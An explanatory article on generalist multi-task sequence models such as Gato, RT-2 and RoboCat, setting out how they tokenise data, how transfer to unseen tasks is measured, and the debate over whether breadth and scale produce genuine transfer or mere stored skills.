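# Does one multi-task sequence model generalise to unseen tasks, and what does its generality change about assessing AI agents?

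## What a multi-task sequence model is and what counts as an unseen task

A multi-task sequence model is a neural network that uses one set of weights to perform many tasks by predicting what comes next in a stream of data. The stream mixes text, camera images and records of past actions, and the output may be a word, a button press or a movement of a robot's joints. The best-known early example is Gato, which the AI company DeepMind presented in May 2022. Later systems of this kind include vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements, and language-model agents, which are large language models running in a loop with tools such as a web browser. Developers hope that training on many tasks also makes a model competent at tasks outside its training data, but researchers dispute whether it does. The answer matters for assessment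 because nobody can test a system on every task a user might set.

An agent chooses its actions using a policy, which Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines as a mapping from the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. The policy also takes the task as an input, so one policy can perform several tasks. Zhu distinguishes the task (the desired outcome) from the environment (a particular kitchen or office) and the embodiment (the agent's body, with its sensors and possible actions). Claims about generalisation are hard to compare largely because any of these can change between training and use.

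### How Gato turns everything into one sequence

Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. Transformers process data as tokens, which are small units represented by integers. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) describes a different conversion for each kind of data. A standard tool splits text into fragments from a vocabulary of 32,000, each with its own integer from 0 to 31,999. Button presses are already discrete and become integers from 0 to 1,023. Joint torques are continuous, so the designers divided the range from −1 to 1 into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023. A torque of 0.3, for instance, becomes token 32,665. Sensor readings can lie far outside that range, so a logarithmic function first compresses them, preserving finer distinctions near zero than among large values.

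Gato cuts each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and orders them row by row. A small image network converts each patch into a vector, while the integer tokens get their vectors from a lookup table. The transformer then processes all the vectors the same way.

Within each time step, the observations always come first, then a separator, then the actions, and the time steps follow in chronological order. In the block-stacking task that Reed and colleagues used, two camera images of 128 by 128 pixels alone take up 128 tokens per step, one per patch. Gato's window of 1,024 tokens therefore holds fewer than eight steps, or less than half a second of robot time at 20 steps per second.

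Training then works as it does for a language model, with one change. For every position in the sequence the network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and the loss penalises low probability on the token that in fact came next:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{b}\sum_{l} m(b,l)\,\log p_\theta\big(s_l^{(b)} \mid s_1^{(b)},\dots,s_{l-1}^{(b)}\big)$$

Here $s_l^{(b)}$ is the token at position $l$ of training sequence $b$, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. The mask $m(b,l)$ equals 1 if the token is text or a recorded action, and 0 otherwise, so errors on images and sensor readings do not add to the loss. The loss trains the model to predict what the recorded agent did next, but does not directly train it to predict how the world would respond. This is behaviour cloning, the supervised copying of recorded actions. The loss does not include rewards, although Reed and colleagues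 used them beforehand to discard weak episodes.

Many tasks share the same body, kind of observation and controls, so the first few observations do not reveal which task the model should perform. Gato uses a prompt to identify the task. In training, a quarter of the sequences began with a piece of another episode, produced by the same agent on the same task. Half of these pieces came from the end of the episode and so showed the goal being reached. At test time, the prompt is by default the first 1,024 tokens of a successful demonstration.

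Gato then acts in a loop. The software adds the first observation to the prompt, and Gato generates the tokens of an action one at a time. The software converts these tokens back into a button press or a set of torques, which it applies to the environment. It then adds the new observation to the sequence, and the cycle repeats.

RT-2, a vision-language-action model from 2023, also outputs movements as tokens, with 256 bins per dimension. Other later systems, such as π0, generate continuous movements directly because bins limit precision. All of these systems use one network that maps a history and a task to the next action.

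### What Gato learned from, and how well

Gato has about 1.2 billion parameters, a size its designers chose so that it could control a real robot in real time. Control data, about 63 million episodes and 1.5 trillion tokens, made up 85% of what the network received in training, and text and captioned images made up the rest. Most of the control data came from other artificial agents, usually specialists trained by reinforcement learning on a single task. Gato is thus largely a product of distillation, in which one network is trained to reproduce the behaviour of others. Not every agent was a single-task specialist. The data for DeepMind Lab, a set of three-dimensional navigation levels, came from one agent trained jointly on 18 levels and then run on 237 more.

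To compare tasks with different scoring systems, Reed and colleagues used a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{expert} - \text{random}}$$

The normalised score gives a policy that acts at random 0% and the expert 100%. If random play earns 20 points in a game, the expert 120 and the model 60, the model's normalised score is 40%. The expert score is the best average that the recorded agent sustained over a long run of episodes, not a skilled human's score. Gato's average normalised score over 50 attempts at each task exceeded 50% on more than 450 of 604 tasks.

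Gato's scores varied widely around that average. Its mean was 93% on BabyAI, a family of instruction-following puzzles on a grid, and 87% on Meta-World, a suite of simulated robot-arm tasks, but 31% on the main set of Atari video games and 26% on simulated bodies controlled from images alone. Gato still matched or beat the average human on 23 of the 51 Atari games, which is possible because the recorded agents score far above humans on many of them. When Reed and colleagues trained a network of the same size on Atari data only, it beat the average human on 44 games. Sharing 1.2 billion parameters among several hundred tasks seems to have reduced Gato's performance, and they suggest that a larger network would do better.

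The paper's count of 604 tasks probably includes eight text and image datasets, since its data tables list those alongside 596 control tasks. More importantly, many of the tasks are similar. DeepMind Lab supplies 254 of them, and versions of the same handcrafted level use almost the same map, differing mainly in wall colours and lighting. Another 110 come from a single suite of simulated bodies, which appears four times: with direct readings of the body's state, with images, and with small and large random changes to its physics. This doesn't make the result wrong, but it does make the number of tasks a poor measure of breadth, and a task left out of such a collection may still have a near-duplicate in it.

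### One method, one network, and transfer

Saying that one AI system does many tasks can mean several things. It may mean only that one learning algorithm works on many tasks. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses the example of DreamerV3, which uses a single training configuration on more than 150 tasks but learns a separate model for each. Gato is a stronger case because it uses the same weights for every task. Reed and colleagues distinguish this from the more common practice of keeping the architecture but learning new weights for each task.

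Whether a multi-task model transfers to tasks outside its training set needs a separate test. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer, another sequence model, was tested this way: it was trained on 41 Atari games and then fine-tuned on five held-out games. Gato's performance on its 450 tasks is good evidence that one set of weights can handle many tasks, but it is no evidence of transfer, because all 450 were in the training data. Reed and colleagues held out four further tasks to test transfer.

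### A ladder of novelty

Calling a task "unseen" means little without stating what is new about it. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) object that each research group tests its own kind of generalisation in its own setting. They propose describing every test as a change to a base task, such as "put carrot on plate". A change is visual if the initial images differ, semantic if the instruction differs, and behavioural if an expert would have to move differently. A single change can be all three. The table below applies these labels to a rougher set of levels that covers games and software as well as robots.

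| What is new | Example, starting from "put carrot on plate" | What changes for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The carrot lies in another spot | Images, movements |
| Object | A courgette replaces the carrot | Images, instruction, movements |
| Goal | The carrot goes into the sink | Instruction, movements |
| Environment | Another kitchen, with a higher and more cluttered counter | Images, movements |
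| Embodiment | Another arm or gripper | Images, movements |
| Kind of task | Tie a bundle of carrots with string, after training only on moving single objects | All three |

Gato's block-stacking experiments test the lower levels of novelty. The blocks start each episode in random positions, one test uses block shapes missing from the training data, and another requires stacking blue on green when all earlier data showed red on blue. *OmniAct* (2026) tests novelty at the level of embodiment by evaluating a robot policy on simulated robots held out from training, where the policy succeeds in 63% of episodes.

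The ladder orders tests by what changes, not by how difficult they are. Luo and colleagues warn against confusing the two in games, since a new mode of a familiar game can alter its rules substantially, while two different titles may share goals and controls. Experiments with Atari modes have shown that a policy can fail when the mode changes within a single game. Changes of wording can also be hard for robots. Gao and colleagues found that openly available vision-language-action models often struggle with semantic changes.

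A single study may also use "unseen" for different degrees of novelty. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute LBM team, 2025) calls a task unseen if the pretraining data contain no demonstrations of it. Some of its unseen tasks are simulated tasks of similar complexity to those in the training data, set in scenes that the data already included. Others are long physical tasks, such as installing a bicycle brake rotor, which the team designed to lie outside several years of earlier data collection. Both uses are legitimate, but success on the simulated tasks supports a much narrower conclusion.

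It is also hard to establish that a task is unseen when a model was pretrained on internet data, because the data may unintentionally include public walkthroughs, recorded play and source code. Luo and colleagues describe a test in which researchers consistently renamed every term in the card game *Slay the Spire*. The test showed that the models' performance depended partly on prior knowledge of the game. Overlap can also be less obvious. DeepMind tested SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in video games, on games held out from its imitation training, but had tuned its image-processing components on images from some of those games. *Goat Simulator 3* was the only held-out game without this overlap.

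### Three ways to meet a new task

How far a task lies from the training data is half of the description. The other half is how much help the model gets.

In a zero-shot test, the model receives only an instruction, with no demonstrations and no change to its weights. In-context learning also leaves the weights fixed, but places demonstrations or the model's own earlier attempts in its input. For example, REGENT, one of the game agents that Luo and colleagues review, retrieves examples from demonstrations of the new game and combines them with a pretrained policy. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing training on data from the new task.

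On tasks Gato was trained on, its demonstration prompt only needs to identify which task to perform. This resembles in-context learning, but would count as such only if the prompt improved performance on tasks that were not in the training data. Reed and colleagues saw no significant improvement on such tasks in early trials and name the short context window as a limitation, so they used fine-tuning for new tasks.

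Zero-shot success on a distant task would be strong evidence that the earlier training carried over. Success after fine-tuning on a thousand demonstrations is much weaker evidence by itself, since a network with no earlier training might have learned the task from the same thousand. Showing that the earlier training helped requires comparing the two networks.

### Measuring transfer, and against what

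The natural comparison is with a model trained from scratch, meaning on the new task only and from random weights. There are two main ways to express the result. One holds the data equal and takes the difference in score:

$$G(n) = S_{\text{pretrained}}(n) - S_{\text{scratch}}(n)$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations of the new task. A negative value is negative transfer: the earlier training did harm. The other way holds the score equal and takes the ratio of the data needed to reach it:

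$$R(s) = \frac{n_{\text{pretrained}}(s)}{n_{\text{scratch}}(s)}$$

Averaged over five complex simulated tasks, the Toyota team's pretrained model needed less than 30% of the data that training from scratch required for similar performance.

Reinforcement learning has more measures of this kind. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) includes the "jumpstart", which is the gain in initial performance on the new task, and the time to reach a chosen threshold. The "transfer ratio" in *Transfer Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) compares final scores rather than amounts of data. The curriculum learning survey also distinguishes "weak transfer", which ignores the resources used in earlier training, from "strong transfer", which counts them. Both formulas above measure weak transfer. If all of Gato's 63 million episodes were counted against one new task, no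 plausible saving in demonstrations could offset them, so the training is worthwhile only across a large number of new tasks.

Either measure can change with the amount of training data, so a report that compares models at only one data size is incomplete. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), a study of one task on a low-cost robot arm, a pretrained model called π0.5 reached the target ball in 27 of 40 trials after 12 demonstrations. ACT, a policy trained from scratch on the same demonstrations, reached it in 6 of 60. But the study found no sign that pretraining raised the best achievable performance on this task with more data, and it recommends trying ACT from scratch once 100 or more demonstrations are available.

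The two models in that comparison also differ in design, so earlier training may not explain the whole gap. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison. The policies it compares on each task differ only in their starting weights, which are either random or taken from one of two pretrained models.

Even a perfectly matched comparison with training from scratch shows only that earlier training helped, not that its breadth did, because training on a single well-chosen task might have helped nearly as much. A third baseline can address this by fine-tuning the most similar single-task model on the new task.

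In an example with invented numbers, the new task is to screw a lid onto a jar. A random policy scores 10 points and an expert 90, and each model gets 50 demonstrations. The nearest specialist is a policy trained only to screw caps onto bottles.

| Starting point (invented numbers) | Raw score | Normalised score | Demonstrations needed to reach 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 26 | 20% | 400 |
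| Bottle-cap specialist, fine-tuned | 58 | 60% | 65 |
| Multi-task model, fine-tuned | 66 | 70% | 50 |

The multi-task model gains 50 percentage points over a model trained from scratch and needs an eighth of the data. Over the specialist, which was trained on one related task, it gains 10 points and needs about 77% of the data. Training on that one task therefore accounts for four-fifths of the 50-point gain.

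For a fair comparison, the specialist should have the same architecture and size as the multi-task model. The experimenter should also choose it before looking at the results, since picking the best of a hundred specialists afterwards would overstate how well specialists do. The multi-task model is more convenient because its user does not have to own a collection of specialists or know which one is nearest to the new task, but this does not prove that skills combine. Reed and colleagues ran a related baseline by pretraining a smaller version of Gato only on data from the same domain as the new task. In simulated block stacking, this narrower model did best overall.

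The smaller gap is also much harder to measure. If the 60% and 70% were success rates over 50 trials each, the number that the Toyota team ran per physical task and condition, the standard error of the difference would be about 9.5 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. A 10-point gap would reach two standard errors only after about 180 trials of each model, whereas 50 trials would clearly show the 50-point gap over training from scratch.

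## The view that one network only stores many separate skills

Gato's critics accept that one set of weights can perform hundreds of tasks, but they doubt that learning one task helps much with another. In their view, Gato stores many separate skills, training on more tasks only adds to them, and a new task benefits only if it closely resembles one of them. If the critics are right, a long list of training tasks is a poor guide to how Gato will perform on any task outside that list.

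### The storage-drive argument

Soon after DeepMind published Gato, one machine-learning researcher compared it to a cloud storage drive holding all the trained policies that supplied Gato's data, plus a short script that picks one and runs it. The researcher agreed that Gato had clearly packed many policies into a single set of parameters, but saw no sign that it could do anything the drive could not. Prompting Gato with a demonstration corresponds to choosing a file, and if no file fits the task, the user has to fine-tune a model in either case.

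Anyone who builds Gato already has most of the specialists that generated its control data. For a new task, they could instead use the whole computing budget to fine-tune the closest specialist. This avoids training Gato, and each fine-tuning step takes less compute because specialists are generally much smaller. Developers can pretrain on one closely related task, a family of similar tasks, or everything they have. Gato takes the last approach, but the critic expected the best choice to lie somewhere between the two extremes.

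Oliver Sourbut (2022), in *Gato's Generalisation*, argued for the same view at greater length, but warned that he was playing devil's advocate and that his considered opinion might differ. He calls Gato's trained networks multi-purpose, but "no more general than the collection of experts they were distilled from". He also doubts that Gato is an especially compact way to store skills. DQN, an earlier system that learned Atari games without demonstrations, used a separate network of just over a million parameters for each game. At that size, one network for each of Gato's 596 control tasks would total about 650 million parameters, just over half of Gato's 1.2 billion. The comparison is only illustrative, since DQN chooses among button presses and could not control a robot arm without changes, but it suggests that fitting all these tasks into 1.2 billion parameters did not take much compression.

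### What happened on the four held-out tasks

The argument that Gato only stores many separate skills would fail if training on other tasks clearly helped it learn new ones. To test this, Reed and colleagues removed all data for four tasks before pretraining, then fine-tuned a model on a limited number of demonstrations of one removed task at a time. The model either started from random weights or had been pretrained on one of three datasets: all the remaining data, only data from the new task's domain, or only text and captioned images. They used a 364-million-parameter version to save computing power and averaged the results over three separately drawn sets of demonstrations.

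| Held-out task | All data | Same domain only | Text and images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (swing a pole upright on a moving cart) | Best | Second best | No better than from scratch |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Best, by a smaller margin | Second best | Worse than from scratch |
| Collecting apples in DeepMind Lab | No visible gain over same domain only | Close to the maximum reward | Better than from scratch |
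| Boxing, an Atari game | Apparently worse than from scratch | Apparently worse than from scratch | Apparently worse than from scratch |

Some critics overstated the case when they called these results mostly or entirely negative. On cart-pole and assembly, the model pretrained on everything did better than the model pretrained only on the task's own domain. The advantage on assembly was small, but it held for every number of demonstrations that Reed and colleagues tried.

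The cart-pole result is harder to attribute to broad training. When Reed and colleagues average Gato's scores by domain, they count each row of their data table as a domain, and the suite of simulated bodies that includes cart-pole fills four rows. If they used the same definition here, the model pretrained on all data had also trained on the same family of bodies with camera images and altered physics, while the same-domain model had not. Some of the all-data model's advantage may therefore have come from tasks closely related to cart-pole that were counted as other domains.

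Sourbut reads the experiment as showing that fine-tuning is fast after pretraining on closely related tasks and slow without it, and that unrelated tasks can do harm, with the Atari game Boxing as his example. Yet the pretraining data contained dozens of other Atari games, so a shared domain does not guarantee that two tasks have useful skills in common. Reed and colleagues suggest that Boxing looks too different from the rest of the data. They also cite earlier research that found transfer between Atari games difficult because the games differ so much in appearance, controls and strategy.

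The apple-collecting task shows some transfer from much less similar data, since pretraining on text and captioned images helped even though it included no actions. Reed and colleagues think the model had learned to process natural-looking images like those in DeepMind Lab. Sourbut largely agrees and proposes testing this by leaving images out of the pretraining data. He also suggests that any training at all might move a network's weights from their poor random starting values into a range where further learning is faster. A model could gain from this "burn-in" without having learned anything relevant to the new task.

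Four held-out tasks is a small sample, and all four come from domains Gato had otherwise trained on. Sourbut asks for more held-out tasks, including more Atari games, and for some well outside the training data. He writes that success on the latter would change his mind substantially. The experiment may also have understated what the full-sized Gato could do, since larger versions of Gato needed fewer demonstrations to adapt in block-stacking tests.

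### Generalist against specialist

A network trained only on Atari beat the average human on 44 games, while Gato did so on 23. If skills supported one another, one might expect Gato to outperform networks trained on a single domain. The Atari-only network fell short in seven games, and in all of them the agents that supplied its training data had also scored below the average human.

Reed and colleagues also trained a network of 79 million parameters, about a fifteenth of Gato's size, on all 50 tasks in the Meta-World suite of simulated arm tasks. It succeeded in 96.6% of attempts on average. Gato, trained on 45 of the tasks, exceeded 90% of the expert score on only three, even though it received information about the simulator's internal state that the small network did not. The two measures differ, so the results cannot be compared directly, but they do not suggest that practice at Atari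 or navigation made Gato better at controlling a robot arm.

Participants in an early online discussion of the Gato paper were impressed that adding tasks did not seem to harm performance on the others. The Atari comparison suggests that it did, although the cause could be interference between tasks or too little capacity or training time for each one.

One result is more favourable to Gato. On the hardest BabyAI puzzle it scored 75%, while two published models trained on that puzzle alone scored 77% and 90%. Those models had a million demonstrations each. Gato's BabyAI data averages about 100,000 episodes per puzzle, so training on the other puzzles may have made up for much of the shortfall in data. However, the puzzles are very similar, and the storage view already allows for transfer between similar tasks.

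### Stacking blue on green

Gato's most impressive result on a new task comes from a real robot arm. Reed and colleagues changed the goal from stacking a red block on a blue one to stacking blue on green. Neither the new goal nor the block shapes appeared in the pretraining data. They spent 2 hours and 45 minutes recording 500 demonstrations by guiding the arm with a 3D mouse, and added some simulated demonstrations of the new goal. After fine-tuning, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A policy trained from scratch on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts, or 0.5%. It consistently moved towards the blue block and occasionally placed it on the green one, but almost never made a stable stack.

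This gap is too large to be chance, and it shows that earlier training can determine whether a robot works. Critics dispute which part of that training was responsible. Gato's pretraining data included about 15,700 episodes of a real arm stacking blocks and 387,000 simulated ones, or roughly 87 and 2,150 hours at 20 seconds per episode. The policy trained from scratch had to learn how to reach, grip and release from the new demonstrations, whereas Gato could already do these things and mainly needed to learn which block went where.

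The view that the network only stores separate skills suggests a different comparison, which is to use the same 500 demonstrations to fine-tune a policy previously trained only to stack blocks. If that policy also reached 60%, then Atari, navigation and text would have contributed nothing. In simulation, the model pretrained only on stacking did best overall, but Reed and colleagues do not report the equivalent test for stacking the blue block on the green one. Their main text also leaves unclear whether the policy trained from scratch received the simulated demonstrations. If it did not, that could explain a little of the gap.

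Their tests on unfamiliar block shapes have a similar weakness. Without fine-tuning, Gato roughly matched an earlier policy trained only to stack, succeeding 24.5% of the time against 23% on one set of shapes and 66.5% against 66% on another. With ten episodes of fine-tuning on the new shapes, it matched the expert that had supplied its data, and with 100 or 1,000 it did better. Beating the expert is less remarkable than it sounds because, as critics pointed out, the expert had never trained on those shapes, so its score was a baseline rather than an upper limit. Reed and colleagues deliberately followed the methods of earlier work, which had also fine-tuned stacking policies on the test shapes.

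### Replies to the critics

Defenders of Gato replied that the drive full of policies may not exist. Behaviour cloning needs only recordings of what an expert did, and the expert may be a person, a search program too slow to use in practice, or an agent that its owner has deleted or will not share. In robotics, an expert trained in simulation can rely on exact object positions that no real camera provides. Gato's BabyAI demonstrations similarly came from a scripted bot with access to information hidden from the player, and nobody could fine-tune that bot for a new task. A clone can also outperform its sources if developers train it only on the sources' best episodes.

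This reply refutes the claim that a collection of specialists is always available as an alternative. It doesn't show that Gato's skills help each other, since a network could copy a thousand human experts and still store what it learned from each one separately.

The other reply concerned scale. If a larger model, trained for longer on more tasks, began to handle new tasks with few or no demonstrations, it would be doing more than storing separate policies. The defender who made this point said he would have been a little surprised to see much transfer in a model as small as Gato, trained on so few tasks. Gato's weak results are therefore not strong evidence against his view, because he and the critic expected roughly the same from Gato and disagreed mainly about later models.

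The critic granted that a larger model might transfer more, but replied that almost anything in machine learning improves with scale. The critic asked whether training on everything would ever be better than using the same resources to train on more data from related tasks. This is a stricter standard than transfer alone, because a broad model might transfer well and still perform worse than a narrower one trained with the same resources. The storage-drive comparison would then be wrong as a description of the model but still useful advice for developers.

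Another objection came from a participant in the earlier discussion, who expected Gato to improve steadily as it grew but thought most of the intelligence would be in the added demonstrations. He thought systems that experiment and plan inside a simulation would eventually improve faster, because Gato could imitate such planning only very inefficiently.

### Looking for the skills inside the network

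The storage view is also a claim about the network's internal processing, which researchers could in principle test directly. Sourbut guesses that each domain leaves an easily recognisable signature in the token stream, because text, images and actions enter the network differently and each environment orders its observations in its own way. The network would learn to detect this signature, tag the input with a task, and route it to processing learned more or less separately for that task. He calls the routing step the most speculative part.

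Reed and colleagues found a pattern inside Gato that is compatible with this view. They averaged the network's internal activity halfway through its layers for 100 episodes of each of 11 tasks, then projected the results onto two dimensions. Episodes of the same task formed clear clusters, and tasks from the same domain lay close together. Even the held-out cart-pole task lay beside a task from the same suite of simulated bodies.

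Sourbut proposes measuring how easily a simple classifier can identify the task from the activity in each layer, and whether this changes abruptly at some depth. This test could confirm that the network tags tasks, but it would provide little evidence about whether the network stores skills separately, because a network that shared all its skills across tasks would still need to identify the task. Distinguishing separate skills from shared ones would require an intervention, such as disabling the parts of the network most active during one task and measuring how much performance drops on the others.

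### Robot benchmarks altered to expose memorisation

Newer robot models usually take a written instruction instead of a demonstration, and many score above 90% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, argue that these scores mostly reflect memorisation. They describe a task as

$$\mathcal{T} = (l, e, G), \qquad e = (\mathcal{W}, \mathcal{O}, R_0)$$

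where $l$ is the instruction, $G$ the test for success, $\mathcal{W}$ the visual surroundings, $\mathcal{O}$ the objects and $R_0$ their starting positions. In the standard LIBERO evaluation, everything except $R_0$ is identical to training, and $R_0$ changes so little that the difference is hard to see. A model could therefore score well by repeating the movements it learned for each scene.

To test for this, Zhou and colleagues changed the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself and the surroundings. They tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, with 50 attempts per task. Changing the positions or the task lowered success rates the most, to 0% in some settings. OpenVLA and π0 failed completely when an object was moved more than 0.2 of the simulator's units from its usual place, while π0.5 still had some success up to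 about 0.4 units. When positions changed in the suite of tasks with varied goals, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts.

The individual examples fit the memorisation account closely. A model trained on the instruction to put the salad dressing in a basket still reached for the dressing's usual position when the bottle was gone, and grasped a can of soup when one stood there instead. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed its movements. In another scene, a model could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

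The random-letter test also shows how a high score on an altered task can mislead. A model that ignores its instruction will pass any test that only rewords the instruction. Zhou and colleagues therefore dismiss much of the apparent stability under changes in wording and object appearance. However, their introduction also reports severe sensitivity to small rewordings, which is hard to reconcile with that stability.

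These failures only partly support the storage view. All the models had been fine-tuned on LIBERO's own tasks before the test, and that narrow training may have caused them to ignore instructions and object positions even if their broader pretraining had not. The experiment shows memorisation in the fine-tuned models, but does not measure how much general skill they had before fine-tuning.

Results on a second altered benchmark, *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), suggest that fine-tuning does matter a great deal. The benchmark changes seven features of the original tasks. The table gives success rates for OpenVLA and for OpenVLA-OFT, which starts from the same pretrained model but is fine-tuned by a different method.

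| What changes | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 0.8% | 56.4% |
| Robot's starting pose | 3.5% | 31.9% |
| Wording of the instruction | 23.0% | 79.5% |
| Lighting | 8.1% | 88.7% |
| Background | 34.8% | 93.3% |
| Image noise | 15.2% | 75.8% |
| Object layout | 28.5% | 74.2% |
| All changes together | 15.6% | 69.6% |

Such scores need a baseline, since an already weak model will also score badly after a change. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a later variant of the benchmark, therefore compares each policy's score with its own score on the unaltered tasks. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the success rate of the policy ABot-M0 fell from 96.75% on the original tasks to 80.03% over 10,030 altered versions with no extra training, so it kept about 83% of its original success rate. It held up better in the suite that varies the objects' spatial arrangement (86%) than in the suites with varied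 goals or long tasks (about 75% each).

The best recent models lose less performance when tasks are altered. The policy introduced in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeded on 98.2% of the original tasks and 87.8% of the altered ones, compared with 85.7% of the altered ones for π0.5. The ΔWAM policy reached 96.2% when the robot started in a different pose, the change that reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate most. Shifts of viewpoint and large rearrangements of objects remain unsolved. But a policy that merely replayed stored movements could not succeed from so many starting poses, so the crudest version of the storage view is untenable for these models.

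A subtler version of this view is still tenable, because the LIBERO-Plus changes leave the goal of each task as it was in training. They test how well a learned skill holds up under new conditions, whereas the changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO, where OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 nearly all failed, come closer to requiring a new skill. The ΔWAM policy also achieved its result without the large-scale pretraining on robot data that several of its competitors had. This kind of robustness evidently doesn't require broad experience of other robot tasks, so a high score on LIBERO-Plus cannot by itself show that such experience transfers.

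## The view that breadth and scale produce transfer

Other researchers accept that Gato showed little transfer, but blame its small size and limited training data. They expect a larger network, trained on many more kinds of task, to apply what it learned on one task to another. If they are right, scaling up the current method will be enough to produce transfer.

### The claim

Nando de Freitas, a senior author of the Gato paper, put the view most boldly when he wrote on Twitter on 14 May 2022, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He was answering an opinion piece in The Next Web, a technology news site, which had compared Gato to a console that stores 600 games. He meant more than size by "scale", since his list of remaining problems included computing efficiency, better memory, more types of data and "innovative data". He wrote that solving them would deliver artificial general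 intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable and wide-ranging as a person. He saw no need for a separate theory of symbols, because he thought large networks could create and manipulate symbols by themselves.

The hypothesis in the Gato paper is more cautious. Reed and colleagues proposed to scale up data, computing power and parameters while continually widening the range of training tasks. They expected the resulting agent to perform many tasks and to learn an even larger number with little extra data, but not to excel at every imaginable task, especially those far from its training data.

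This hypothesis combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that, with enough training tasks, most new tasks will closely resemble one of them. Someone who thinks Gato only stores separate skills can accept this. The second, stronger claim is that breadth changes how a network learns, so that it also does better on tasks that don't closely resemble any in its training.

The robotics company Physical Intelligence now defends a version of the stronger claim. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), it suggests that the ability to learn from new kinds of data may appear in robot models only above a certain scale, just as some abilities of large language models, such as in-context learning, do.

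### How breadth could produce transfer

A network trained only on demonstrations of a robot arm picking up one mug from one spot can fit them by memorising a fixed series of movements. If the demonstrations cover a thousand kitchens, with mugs, pans and bottles in different places, memorising a series for each takes much more capacity than learning one procedure that finds an object and moves the gripper to it. That procedure might also work in a kitchen outside the training data. Gwern's essay *Scaling hypothesis* suggests a similar explanation for neural networks in general. Small networks with little data learn superficial or memorised patterns, but sufficiently hard and varied problems can force networks to learn something more general.

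On this view, memorising is the easier solution while the training set is narrow, so a few extra tasks only add a few memorised solutions. This could explain why a small experiment finds no transfer and a larger one does. But supporters can attribute any failure to insufficient data, so the view is testable only if researchers increase breadth in steps and look for the point where transfer begins.

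Language may help transfer because the instruction "pick up the egg" is the same for a robot with two fingers and a robot with three, even though their movements have little in common. Reed and colleagues hoped that language would connect otherwise incompatible bodies and let an agent recombine familiar parts into new behaviour. A robot that can pick up carrots and put cups in the sink might put a carrot in the sink without a demonstration. But recombination is not automatic. In the LIBERO-PRO tests, a model failed when one instruction combined two familiar tasks.

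### Larger models, same tasks

Reed and colleagues trained versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After training on the same amount of data, the larger models had higher average scores, but every task in that average was also in the training data. A larger network should do better on those tasks even if it stored each skill separately, so the higher scores are not evidence of transfer. The only evidence on new tasks comes from simulated block stacking, where larger models needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to unfamiliar shapes.

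In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) trained transformers with 10, 40 and 200 million parameters on 41 Atari games and measured their performance on those games and on five held-out ones: Alien, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Space Invaders and Star Gunner. The training data consisted of 4.1 billion steps of play by agents that had each learned one game, and covered every stage of their learning from beginner to expert.

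Copying all this play would also reproduce the beginners' mistakes. To avoid this, the model learns to predict the return, the total reward still to come, before it predicts an action. During play, it favours high returns by sampling from an adjusted distribution:

$$\log P(R \mid h, \text{expert}) = \log P_\theta(R \mid h) + \kappa\,\frac{R - R_{\text{low}}}{R_{\text{high}} - R_{\text{low}}} + \text{constant}$$

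Here $R$ is the return and $h$ is the history so far. Lee and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 10 and let returns range from −20 to 100, so each extra 12 points of return multiplies the probability weight by about 2.7. The first term still counts, so the sampled return tends to be both high and plausible in the current position. The model then picks an action that fits that return.

The largest model scored 126% of human level on the games it was trained on, compared with 101% for the play it learned from. Models trained on a single game still did best. Scores rose steadily with model size, and the increase was larger than chance variation between training runs would explain. Five runs of the 40-million-parameter model averaged 95%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

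Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each held-out game, using 1% of the recorded play for that game. Scores on these games also rose with model size, so the effect of scale extended beyond the training tasks. The study did not establish whether the model could play a new game without further training.

The study's evidence that pretraining helped is less direct. Its only baseline trained from scratch uses a different type of network and a different method, conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns to estimate the value of each action from recorded play. The gap between that baseline and the transformer could come from the method rather than from pretraining. A better comparison is between CQL with and without pretraining on the other 41 games, and the pretrained version did better. Size did not help every method, however. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned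 larger CQL models on the new games, performance fell sharply.

Lee and colleagues conclude that larger models and larger sets of tasks would probably both improve performance, but they tested only larger models, all trained on the same 41 games.

### More tasks and more robots

Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues at DeepMind (2023) applied Gato's design to a narrower problem with more relevant data. In *RoboCat*, they trained a network of about Gato's size on 240 tasks in which robot arms moved objects on a table. They specified each task with a picture of the finished result instead of a demonstration.

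To test new tasks, a second model of the same size trained on only some of the building tasks, such as stacking and pyramids, with particular objects and goals held out. Its results without fine-tuning were mixed. In simulation, it could stack unfamiliar objects with one type of arm and stack blue on green with another, but it could not stack blue on green with the first arm. On a real arm, its success rate at stacking blue on green was 0%. After fine-tuning on the same 500 real demonstrations Gato had used, it reached 88%, compared with Gato's 60%.

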